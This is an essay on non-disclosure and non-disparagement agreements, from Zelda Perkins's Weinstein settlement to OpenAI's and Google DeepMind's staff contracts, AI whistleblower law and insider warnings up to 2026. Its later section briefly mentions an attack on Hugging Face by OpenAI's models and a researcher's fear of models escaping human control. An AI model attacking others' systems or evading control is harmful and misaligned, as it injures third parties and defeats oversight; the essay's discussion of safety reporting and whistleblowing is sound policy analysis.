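Under the final terms, she could not discuss the events with friends or family. She could speak to a therapist, a lawyer or an accountant only if that person signed an NDA first. If a civil or criminal case arose, she had to give Weinstein's lawyers 48 hours' notice and use her "best endeavours" to avoid disclosing anything. She had to help Miramax prevent anyone she had already told from talking. She and her colleague could not discuss the agreement even with each other, and they did not speak again until late 2017. Neither was allowed to keep a copy of the agreement.

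Perkins also got promises in return. Weinstein had to have three years of therapy, and Miramax had to appoint three people to handle complaints, one of them an attorney. If he settled another claim within two years, Miramax had to tell Disney or dismiss him. That last promise resembles an information escrow, since a second complaint would have released the first. But it relied on Miramax to report its own breach. Perkins had the right to check compliance for three years but gave up after about one because she found the process so demoralising. She says Weinstein and Miramax ignored the terms.

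She could not find work in the film industry. Interviewers hinted that she had been having an affair with Weinstein, and she could deny it but not explain why she had left. She moved abroad for five years. Her colleague went to a counsellor but was too afraid of breaking the agreement to talk about what had happened.

Perkins broke the agreement in October 2017, after the Times published its investigation. According to Legal Business, she first asked a media lawyer for advice on going public, then lost patience with the slow search for a copy of the agreement and went ahead. The large law firms she approached would not represent her. She suspects they didn't want to oppose a kind of agreement they drew up for their own clients.

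She had been willing to go first in 1998, but when she spoke in 2017, many others already had. The agreement is an obvious reason for the delay, but her lawyers had talked her out of going to the police or Disney before there was any contract to sign. Without the agreement, she might have told her story in 1998 and been ignored, like the women in the Boston Phoenix.

The contract was also unusual. Miramax's lawyer, Mark Mansell, told the committee that withholding a copy was "very, very rare". Max Winthrop, who chaired the Law Society's employment law committee, said a standard agreement lets the employee talk to a spouse and to regulators.

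### Why it matters who signs

Settlement NDAs mostly bind people who speak up early, because a company has no reason to buy the silence of someone who has not complained. Perkins, Andrea Constand and Ambra Battilana all complained when hardly anyone else had, and all three settled.

In the example of ten women with thresholds from 0 to 9, suppose the producer settles with one of them and she stays silent. If her threshold is 9, the other nine still speak. If it is 1, only the woman with threshold 0 speaks, and if it is 0, nobody does. Silencing one of the ten at random would leave an average of 4.5 speakers. A company that settles with whoever complains first leaves far fewer, even without knowing anyone's threshold.

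The example exaggerates the effect because each woman depends on every woman before her. Suppose the thresholds were instead 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. A company that silenced one of the two women with a threshold of 1 would still face nine accusers. A settlement therefore does the most harm when very few people are willing to speak early. With enough victims, someone eventually speaks out, as happened with Weinstein despite his eight or more settlements.

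Secrecy terms signed on hiring, unlike those in settlements, can cover the whole staff. They can keep everyone quiet without frightening anyone into permanent silence. Suppose each of ten women will speak once a certain number of others have, and only one is willing to go first. If a secrecy term makes each woman wait for one more person to speak before her, the woman who would have gone first now waits too, and nobody speaks.

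Settlements also keep victims from finding out about one another. In the two-victim illustration, the woman who had read the newspapers put her chance of support at 0.54, above the 0.375 she needed. If she suspects that half of the women who would have reported the harasser have already signed NDAs, her chance of support falls to 0.27, so she stays quiet even though she is 90% sure that she is not his only victim. Without the newspaper stories, she might not suspect that he had any other victims.

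An employer's managers may know about several settlements involving the same man, while each complainant thinks she is the first. His next employer may know nothing. Suzanne McKie, a lawyer who specialises in harassment, told MPs that references in the City of London often state only a person's job and dates of employment.

An invalid clause can deter people too. Perkins thought she would probably go to jail if she spoke, and nobody told her the agreement might be unenforceable. Mansell told the committee that breaking it could never have been a crime. At the Presidents Club, a men-only charity dinner in London, hostesses reportedly had to sign away their right to complain before their shift began. Winthrop said such a term had always been void, but it could still have deterred a hostess who didn't know that. Perkins argues that the whole purpose of these agreements is to intimidate people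 so that nobody tests them in court.

McKie wanted every settlement to state in bold type that the signatory could go to the police. Gareth Brahams, who chaired the Employment Lawyers Association, suggested making it a crime to leave such a statement out.

### What the new laws cover

Governments have mostly acted against one kind of agreement at a time.

| Law | In force | What it does | What it leaves alone |
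|---|---|---|---|
| US law on forced arbitration | March 2022 | Lets people take sexual harassment or assault claims to court despite an earlier arbitration clause | Arbitration agreed after the dispute began |
| US Speak Out Act | December 2022 | Makes pre-dispute secrecy and non-disparagement terms unenforceable in sexual harassment or assault disputes | Settlement NDAs |
| California law on settlements | January 2019 | Bans terms that hide the facts of a sexual harassment claim | Claims never filed with a court or agency, and secrecy about the sum |
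| California law on employment terms | January 2019 | Stops employers requiring silence about unlawful acts in return for a job, raise or bonus | Trade secrets |
| UK Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 | October 2025 | Lets victims of crime report it or seek support despite an NDA | Older NDAs |
| UK Employment Rights Act 2025 | due January 2027 | Voids terms that stop workers speaking about harassment or discrimination | Older NDAs and, for now, freelancers |

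California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, extended the state's limits on NDAs from sexual harassment to all harassment and discrimination. Illinois and New Jersey have also limited NDAs in employment contracts. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) counts fourteen states that restricted NDAs about harassment or discrimination between 2018 and 2022.

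The American laws would do little for someone in Perkins's position. The Speak Out Act does not cover settlements like hers, and California's 2018 ban would not apply because she settled without filing a claim anywhere. Many early complainants probably settle at the same stage, since a company that wants secrecy has a strong reason to pay before there is a public record.

The British law goes further because it covers settlements as well as employment contracts. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 24 November, announced that the law would take effect in January 2027, months earlier than planned. The law protects witnesses as well as victims, and the government promised that victims of crime would be free to speak to anyone, including the media. *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take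 Effect* (2026), an early December note from the law firm VWV, explains that the law covers non-disparagement clauses but not agreements signed before January 2027. It would therefore not apply to the agreement Perkins signed, though she would be largely free to speak if she had signed the same agreement in 2027.

A minister conceded that the changes would "not cover freelancers or fans", according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham moves to curb gagging orders after Brand conviction*. The gap is awkward because the government announced the changes after the comedian Russell Brand was convicted of raping a fan. It would also have mattered in Weinstein's case, since many of the actresses who accused him were not his employees. The government has promised to set out its next steps on the gap in 2027.

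British law can also protect workers who report wrongdoing, whatever their NDA says. Since April 2026, it has expressly covered reports of sexual harassment, according to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*. But as Brahams explained to the MPs in 2018, the protection applies only to disclosures made to certain people in certain circumstances, and telling an MP would not ordinarily count.

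### What happened after the laws changed

Sockin and colleagues studied the laws on employment terms in California, Illinois and New Jersey using current and former employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. They checked whether reviews changed more in those states than elsewhere, and more in industries where NDAs are common, such as professional services, where 70% of workers have them, than in industries where they are rarer, such as construction (41%). Comparing industries helps avoid mistaking a general rise in anger about harassment, whether nationwide or in those three states, for an effect of the laws.

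After the laws took effect, average ratings fell by about 5% in an industry with typical NDA use, and mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to conceal personal details such as their job title. Most of the change came from people writing their first review. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) is a later version of the research. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises it, with slightly larger figures of 6% and 24%. It also reports that reviewers wrote more about their employers' faults but no more about their strengths.

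These results are the best evidence for premise 5, but they don't show that the NDA limits caused the whole effect. The three laws also strengthened protection against retaliation. In the 2022 paper, news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed accounts for 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment, and the Weinstein scandal had a similar but temporary effect. Publicity may be necessary for the limits to work, because a worker who has never heard that her clause is void has no reason to act differently. Glassdoor reviews are also usually anonymous, so writing one takes much less courage than accusing a boss by name.

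Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, the press also published more articles about the affected firms, and more negative ones. The increase was concentrated among well-known firms with many employees. News coverage is closer to public disclosure than a review is, but the number of articles does not show how many employees talked to reporters.

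In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (2026), deHaan, Wang and colleagues report that workplaces became safer and companies filled vacancies faster after states limited NDAs. But Chen and colleagues, who followed more than 50,000 American startups from 2014 to 2022, found that those in states that weakened NDAs hired about 8% fewer women a year than those elsewhere. The drop was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated firms, and the same startups did not hire fewer women in other states. More male managers left the affected startups, which also promoted more women.

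Chen and colleagues think that the startups saw women as a legal risk, because a woman who was harassed could now say so publicly. They cannot rule out that women became warier of startups, but that would probably have raised women's pay relative to men's, and their relative pay did not rise. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. If it is right, some of the women who lost out on jobs had no complaint to disclose.

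None of these studies isolates the effect of settlement NDAs, so the claim that settlements silence people who would otherwise have started a wave of disclosures rests on cases like Perkins's and on reasoning about thresholds for speaking out.

### The case for confidentiality

Some complainants want secrecy. Brahams, who mainly represents employees, told the MPs that fewer people would complain without NDAs. He said most of his clients were anxious even about ringing a lawyer. They did not want to spend a year preparing for a hearing where a barrister would question whether they had been harassed, so they complained in the hope of a settlement. Many employers, he said, would not settle without confidentiality. Winthrop said that complainants were often as keen on confidentiality as employers. Brahams added that some people accused of harassment have done nothing wrong, and that an NDA protects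 them too.

When an MP asked Brahams for evidence, he cited his own experience, which is relevant but comes from clients who had already found a lawyer. American data are weak evidence against his view. Sockin and colleagues found signs that complaints to federal agencies rose after the three state laws, and California's law on employment terms took effect on the same day as its ban on secrecy in settlements. If banning secrecy put many people off complaining, the effect was too small to show in those data.

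Secrecy can also raise the payment. Suppose fighting a claim would cost a company £40,000 in fees and damages, and publicity would cost another £100,000. The company would pay up to £140,000 for a settlement that guarantees silence, but only about £40,000 for one that leaves the complainant free to talk to reporters. Perkins's settlement fits this pattern. The other side quickly agreed to nearly seven times the salaries her lawyers had suggested, then spent days arguing about what she could say. But one case can't show how much of the money was for silence, and comparisons are difficult because so many settlements are secret.

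Jess Phillips, one of the MPs, replied that a settlement and an NDA are different things. Rose McGowan's settlement with Weinstein contained no NDA, according to Doughty Street Chambers. An employer can also protect a complainant's privacy without silencing her, by promising not to name her. California's 2018 law takes roughly this approach, letting a claimant ask for her identity, but not the facts of her claim, to stay hidden. McKie thought that if people settled to avoid a hearing, the government should make hearings less unpleasant.

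Perkins herself told the MPs that there was a place for NDAs that benefit both sides. The British government has proposed exempting what it calls an "excepted agreement" from its ban. The worker would have to take independent legal advice and state in writing that she preferred an NDA, and she would have 14 days to change her mind. The Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026), the consultation on the rules, also proposed a list of people she could always talk to, such as a lawyer or a doctor. By early December 2026 the government had not responded to the consultation, so employers did not yet know whether the exception would exist.

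Doyle Clayton's *Ban on NDAs concerning workplace harassment/discrimination* explains that one question in the consultation was whether an employer could suggest such an agreement or only the worker could. If a company can offer £140,000 with silence and £40,000 without it, a worker who needs the money will probably say she prefers silence. Advice and a cooling-off period would protect her from a contract like Perkins's, but the next woman her harasser targets would be no more likely to learn that someone had complained before.

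## Contracts, equity and law that bind AI company staff

Harassment settlements usually bind people who have already complained, while AI companies have used agreements that bind people who may have nothing to complain about yet. Much more money can depend on these agreements, and much of it is equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of a company's value. Employees typically earn a grant of equity gradually over about four years, and the part they have already earned is called "vested".

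An AI insider who criticises an employer may lose the job and any equity that has not vested. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so someone with a reputation for disloyalty can't easily move to another. Former employees no longer have a job to lose, but they may still hold vested equity worth more than several years' salary. The company may also sue them if they break a contract by speaking, and even someone with a good defence needs money for a lawyer.

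Owning equity is itself a mild reason to keep quiet. An employee with $2 million in equity loses $20,000 if her warning lowers the company's value by 1%. If the company could cancel her equity because she spoke, she would risk the full $2 million. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been making this threat to departing employees.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. OpenAI asked him, like other leavers, to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. He refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said that this was about 85% of his family's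 net worth.

The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. Former staff who signed were barred for life from criticising OpenAI and could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Their colleagues could therefore have mistaken their silence for contentment, much as Zelda Perkins's interviewers drew the wrong conclusion when she could not explain why she had left Miramax. Kokotajlo was free to describe the terms because he had not accepted them.

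OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the equity provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

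A company's threat to cancel equity can deter former employees from speaking even if the company has never carried it out. If a former employee with $2 million in equity thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel it for speaking, her expected loss would be $100,000. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk of losing nearly everything they own. This may be why William Saunders still worried about his shares after OpenAI told him it did not intend to enforce his agreement.

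A private company can also put pressure on former staff without cancelling their equity, because they can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI's rules for these sales had favoured current employees over former ones. OpenAI said it would treat both groups equally in future.

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 a co-founder acknowledged this in reply to questions on an online forum and said the company was removing the terms. Kokotajlo's refusal thus led to changes at Anthropic as well.

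### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* quotes her as saying that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. She criticised the company anyway because she thought it was in the public interest, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*.

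Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, also over military work, posted the clause on X the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures, the reports of wrongdoing that British whistleblowing law protects. Kirsch has said he formally raised the clause with the company in September and nothing changed.

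Liguori's interview led current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". The Washington Post reviewed a contract and spoke to two current employees, who asked for anonymity. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that one argued the public often learns about harms from AI only when staff speak up.

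On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer extended the ban beyond their employment. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, which the employees wanted. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, points out that promising not to use a clause is different from deleting it. A later executive could decide otherwise, and an employee who wants to criticise Google in 2040 would have to rely on an internal message from 2026.

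The clause could deter only people who knew about it, such as Kirsch. Employees who first read it in October 2026 can't have been keeping quiet because of it before then. They may have been afraid of losing their jobs, or they may have had nothing they wanted to say. Kirsch's and Liguori's disclosures had opposite effects on these employees, who learned that they had signed away more than they thought and, nine days later, that Google said it would not hold leavers to the clause.

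### A clause that everyone signs

A non-disparagement clause that a whole staff signs can keep everyone quiet by making each person slightly more cautious, as can the secrecy terms that some employers impose when they hire. For example, ten researchers might each need a different number of colleagues to speak first, from 0 to 9. Without the clause, the first speaks and the others follow one by one. If the clause makes each researcher wait for one more colleague, nobody goes first.

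Suppose an eleventh person, who never signed, criticises the company. The researcher whose threshold is 1 joins, then the one whose threshold is 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. Someone who signed but decides to ignore the clause would have the same effect. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, and Liguori, who broke the terms, are important for this reason. A company that relies on such a clause therefore has a reason to get every leaver's signature.

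The effect depends on how much the clause frightens people. If it raised every threshold by three, two people speaking from outside would bring in no one, but three would bring in all ten researchers. Losing $2 million would presumably raise most people's thresholds more than a remote chance of a lawsuit would.

A promise not to enforce the clause may also fail to restore the original thresholds. If it reassures nine of the ten researchers but not the one who would have gone first, the thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and still nobody speaks. Deleting the clause would reassure that researcher too. The employees who asked Google to change their contracts therefore had a practical reason to insist on deletion, even if the company meant what it said.

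The two cases fit this reasoning but don't show how large the effect is. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter less than two weeks after OpenAI retreated, as one would expect if its clause had been holding people back. But OpenAI was in the news throughout those weeks, so staff also had an unusually large audience. Six of the thirteen remained anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI, so the clause was probably not their only worry.

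### Trade secrets and criticism

The table shows how a typical NDA and a typical non-disparagement clause would apply to four things a former employee might want to say.

| Statement | Typical NDA | Typical non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause human extinction | Allowed | Allowed, if it criticises no company |
| The company is reckless | Allowed | Forbidden |
| How the company trained its newest model | Forbidden | Allowed |
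| The newest model failed a safety test, and the company released it anyway | Forbidden if the result is confidential | Forbidden |

Even chief executives commonly make the first statement, and staff seem most likely to conceal the second. Liguori could make much of her criticism without revealing a secret, since Google's contracts with the Pentagon and the Israeli government were already public.

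AI companies have a strong case for keeping some things secret. A rival that learned how a model was trained could save a great deal of money, and a government that stole the model could use it without the company's safeguards. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff, guard against insider threats and prevent theft of their models. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) quotes Banks as saying that adversaries are working to steal the technology. Disclosing safety information can also be dangerous. If an employee published the prompts that got a model to help with making a biological weapon, as proof of the risk, the prompts would also help anyone trying to make one.

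Spider's Web adds that criticising the company does not make an employee an impartial judge. She may misjudge a risk, lack the full context, or disagree with a lawful business decision. The company may be unable to rebut her without revealing its own secrets, so her mistakes could go uncorrected. People might also raise fewer doubts in meetings if they expected to read about them in the press.

These are good reasons for NDAs but poor reasons for a lifetime ban on all criticism. A company doesn't need a special contract to sue a former employee for defamation if she makes a false factual claim that damages it. The best case for a non-disparagement clause is a voluntary bargain in which a departing employee accepts extra severance pay and both sides agree not to disparage each other. OpenAI's exit agreement was much worse, because departing employees who refused to sign would lose money they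 had already earned.

The last statement in the table is harder to deal with. A failed safety test may be both a trade secret and something the public badly needs to know, and the NDA would still bind the employee if the non-disparagement clause were removed. Companies also tell such employees to use internal channels, as Google has, but those channels work only if managers listen. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

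### The Right to Warn letter

The thirteen employees published their letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", on 4 June 2024. Kokotajlo and Saunders were among them. The letter made four requests of companies that build advanced AI:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and do not retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits.
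2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns publicly as well, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

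The first request covers clauses like OpenAI's. The third lets companies protect trade secrets, and the fourth limits that protection. An employee who knew about the failed safety test would first have to report it through the anonymous process. If that failed, she could go public, though under the letter she should still avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

Companies would find the fourth request the hardest to accept because somebody has to decide when the other processes have failed. If the board investigates and concludes that the model is safe enough, an employee who still disagrees may think the process has failed, while the board thinks it has worked. The letter proposed that staff remain free to go public until an adequate anonymous process existed. A trusted independent organisation would make the question easier to settle, since an employee whose concern it had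 reviewed and rejected would find it harder to claim that nobody had listened.

### Why ordinary American law misses the danger

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some reasons, but most focus on reports of illegal conduct. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives useful help to people designing a pathogen, and releases it anyway. If no statute forbids the release, an employee who objects has no violation to report. The Right to Warn letter complained of this gap.

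Trade secrets law has the same gap. Since 2016, a federal statute has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who revealed the pathogen results to an official might therefore have no protection under either the whistleblower laws or the trade secrets statute.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to the rewards that the government pays to some whistleblowers. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law, and the agency has applied it to private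 companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up such rewards. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The SEC rule can remove an obstacle to reporting to the SEC, but the information still has to concern securities law. An employee could try to bring a safety problem under the rule by arguing that the company had misled investors about its testing. That argument would not help if the company had told investors the truth about a serious risk.

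### The law in December 2026

Several governments have long covered dangers that break no law, or have tried to. The table compares their laws with the SEC rule. The last column is the most relevant to an AI insider who wants to warn the public.

| Law | Status | Concerns it covers | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower rule | In force | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
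| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not enacted | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to deal with serious dangers | Regulators, Congress and managers |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | In force | Crimes, other legal breaches, dangers to health and safety, and some other failures | Employers and regulators, or the public on stricter conditions |
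| EU whistleblower directive | In force, and extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Employers and authorities, or the public in limited circumstances |

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most capable AI systems from using contracts or punishment to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and regular updates on the company's response to a report.

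SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Jacob Coxon would probably not have qualified, since he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. An engineer who discovers a danger by accident would have the same problem. The law also does not protect a post on X, even by someone who runs safety tests.

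The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover many more people because it protects current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job. Besides breaches of federal law, they could report a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The pathogen example would qualify if the employee reasonably believed that the company had not dealt with the danger. A researcher who feared that some future model would escape human control might have more trouble showing that the danger was "specific".

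Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue if the department did not decide the case within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The bill would also bar discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so it might have stopped OpenAI from cancelling Kokotajlo's equity for writing to Congress. It would not have protected him from retaliation for talking to Vox, since it does not list journalists or the public among those who may receive a report.

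The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support in both parties. MeriTalk lists three Republican and three Democratic senators behind it, led by Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it. Yet in late September 2026, sixteen months after introducing the bill, Grassley was still trying to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as still pending on 5 November.

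Objections blocked two other AI bills at around the same time. Rand Paul stopped John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better first (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A Republican objection stopped a safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

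Grassley's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first, and someone would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and voters seem to want action on AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the committee that handles the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a House proposal to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If that included SB 53's whistleblower provisions, staff in California could lose some protection, depending on what Congress put in their place.

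In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already lets a worker report information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a likely danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Section 43J voids any agreement with her employer so far as it would stop such a disclosure. Google's lifetime clause therefore can't lawfully prevent a DeepMind researcher from making a protected disclosure, although the clause doesn't mention this exception.

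But protection is harder to get for a disclosure to the public. In most cases a worker who goes to a newspaper must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably overall. She must usually have told her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if she did. The requirements are looser if the failure she discloses is exceptionally serious, and a credible risk of mass deaths might qualify.

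Section 43J also protects disclosures of information, and much criticism discloses none. A researcher who says that Google has abandoned its principles is mainly giving an opinion, so the clause might still bind her. This uncertainty can lead to disputes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* describes a DeepMind engineer who argues that he was acting as a whistleblower when he gave colleagues leaflets about Google's work for the Israeli government. Google disputes his account. The British ban on gagging terms due in January 2027 won't resolve the uncertainty, because it covers only harassment and discrimination.

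One DeepMind employee doubted the lifetime clause was enforceable but thought it would intimidate people anyway. Perkins made the same argument about her settlement. A lawyer can tell an employee that a term is void, but she may have to win in court to be sure.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and contracts cannot waive that protection. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored such a risk might be breaking the law. The directive also protects public disclosures if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The protection will mainly help staff in the companies' EU offices, but most AI insiders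 work in the United States or Britain.

Laws of this kind do more to support reports to officials than to support a disclosure cascade. If an engineer tells the California attorney general about a danger, her colleagues will probably never know, so her report does not count toward anyone's threshold for speaking out. Ten engineers could each make a protected report while believing that they were the only one. The officials would know about all ten and could investigate, which might be more useful than ten posts on X, but the engineers' colleagues would learn of the reports only if the officials made something public.

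### Advice before speaking

An AI insider may be unsure whether there is anything to report. A safety researcher who sees a worrying test result may not know whether it is normal at other companies or whether a specialist would find it alarming. Asking a colleague could reveal her doubts to management, and asking an outsider could break her NDA.

Third Opinion, a free service of the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, tries to get around this. An insider anonymously submits a question that contains no confidential information, such as whether a certain kind of test is adequate for a certain kind of risk. The service finds independent experts and passes back their answers. The insider can then drop the concern, raise it inside the company with better arguments, or look for a lawyer. Karl Koch, the initiative's founder, co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so its case for stronger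 whistleblower laws comes partly from people who work with whistleblowers.

Third Opinion helps at an earlier stage than Psst, which waits for a second person with a similar concern. Its role is like that of a friend who tells a woman that what her boss did was harassment, except that the friend usually hears the whole story. An expert who sees only a question with the secrets removed may miss a detail that makes the case dangerous or harmless.

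Employees can speak more freely to a lawyer, who has a duty to keep the conversation confidential. In Britain, telling a lawyer about a failure in order to get advice is a protected disclosure, and the charity Protect runs a free advice line for workers. In the United States, non-profits such as the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center help whistleblowers, and both have endorsed Grassley's bill. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the Right to Warn group without charge. A lawyer can tell an employee that a clause is void or that a regulator is a safer audience than a newspaper. In most American cases, though, a lawyer would also have to tell her that the company may be able to fire her for warning the public about a lawful danger.

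## When AI company staff spoke publicly, 2023 to 2026

AI insiders were warning the public well before the disputes over their contracts became news. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg recalls that Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The table lists the best-known warnings between then and September 2026.

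| Date | Who spoke | What they said | Size or reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the Right to Warn letter | Companies should let staff voice concerns about risk | Six stayed anonymous |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
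| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of the leading AI companies, in the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed |

William Saunders also told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions on its own, as the newsletter Understanding AI notes.

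The July letter followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI and that Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher there, had coined the word "pacing". More than a thousand people had endorsed the idea of slowing AI down two months before Jacob Coxon resigned. But the letter asked for government tools, so people could sign it without admitting they were frightened or accusing their employer of recklessness.

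Other insiders were more specific but hid their names. AIWI, the whistleblower initiative behind Third Opinion, has summarised sixteen anonymous disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI. According to one, companies had cut the time for testing flagship models from months to days. Leike, Sharma and the July signatories mostly expressed opinions under their own names. One would expect this if staff feared punishment more for revealing facts than for holding views.

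### The week of 8 September 2026

Two senior people at OpenAI spoke before Coxon did. On Sunday 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on his blog that he feared nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly. RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* adds that he called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. On Tuesday Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." He added that he wasn't sure.

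Coxon posted his resignation a few hours later. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread of seven posts he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". The behaviour he describes closely resembles preference falsification, although these people were understating their fear rather than denying it. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* gives the full wording.

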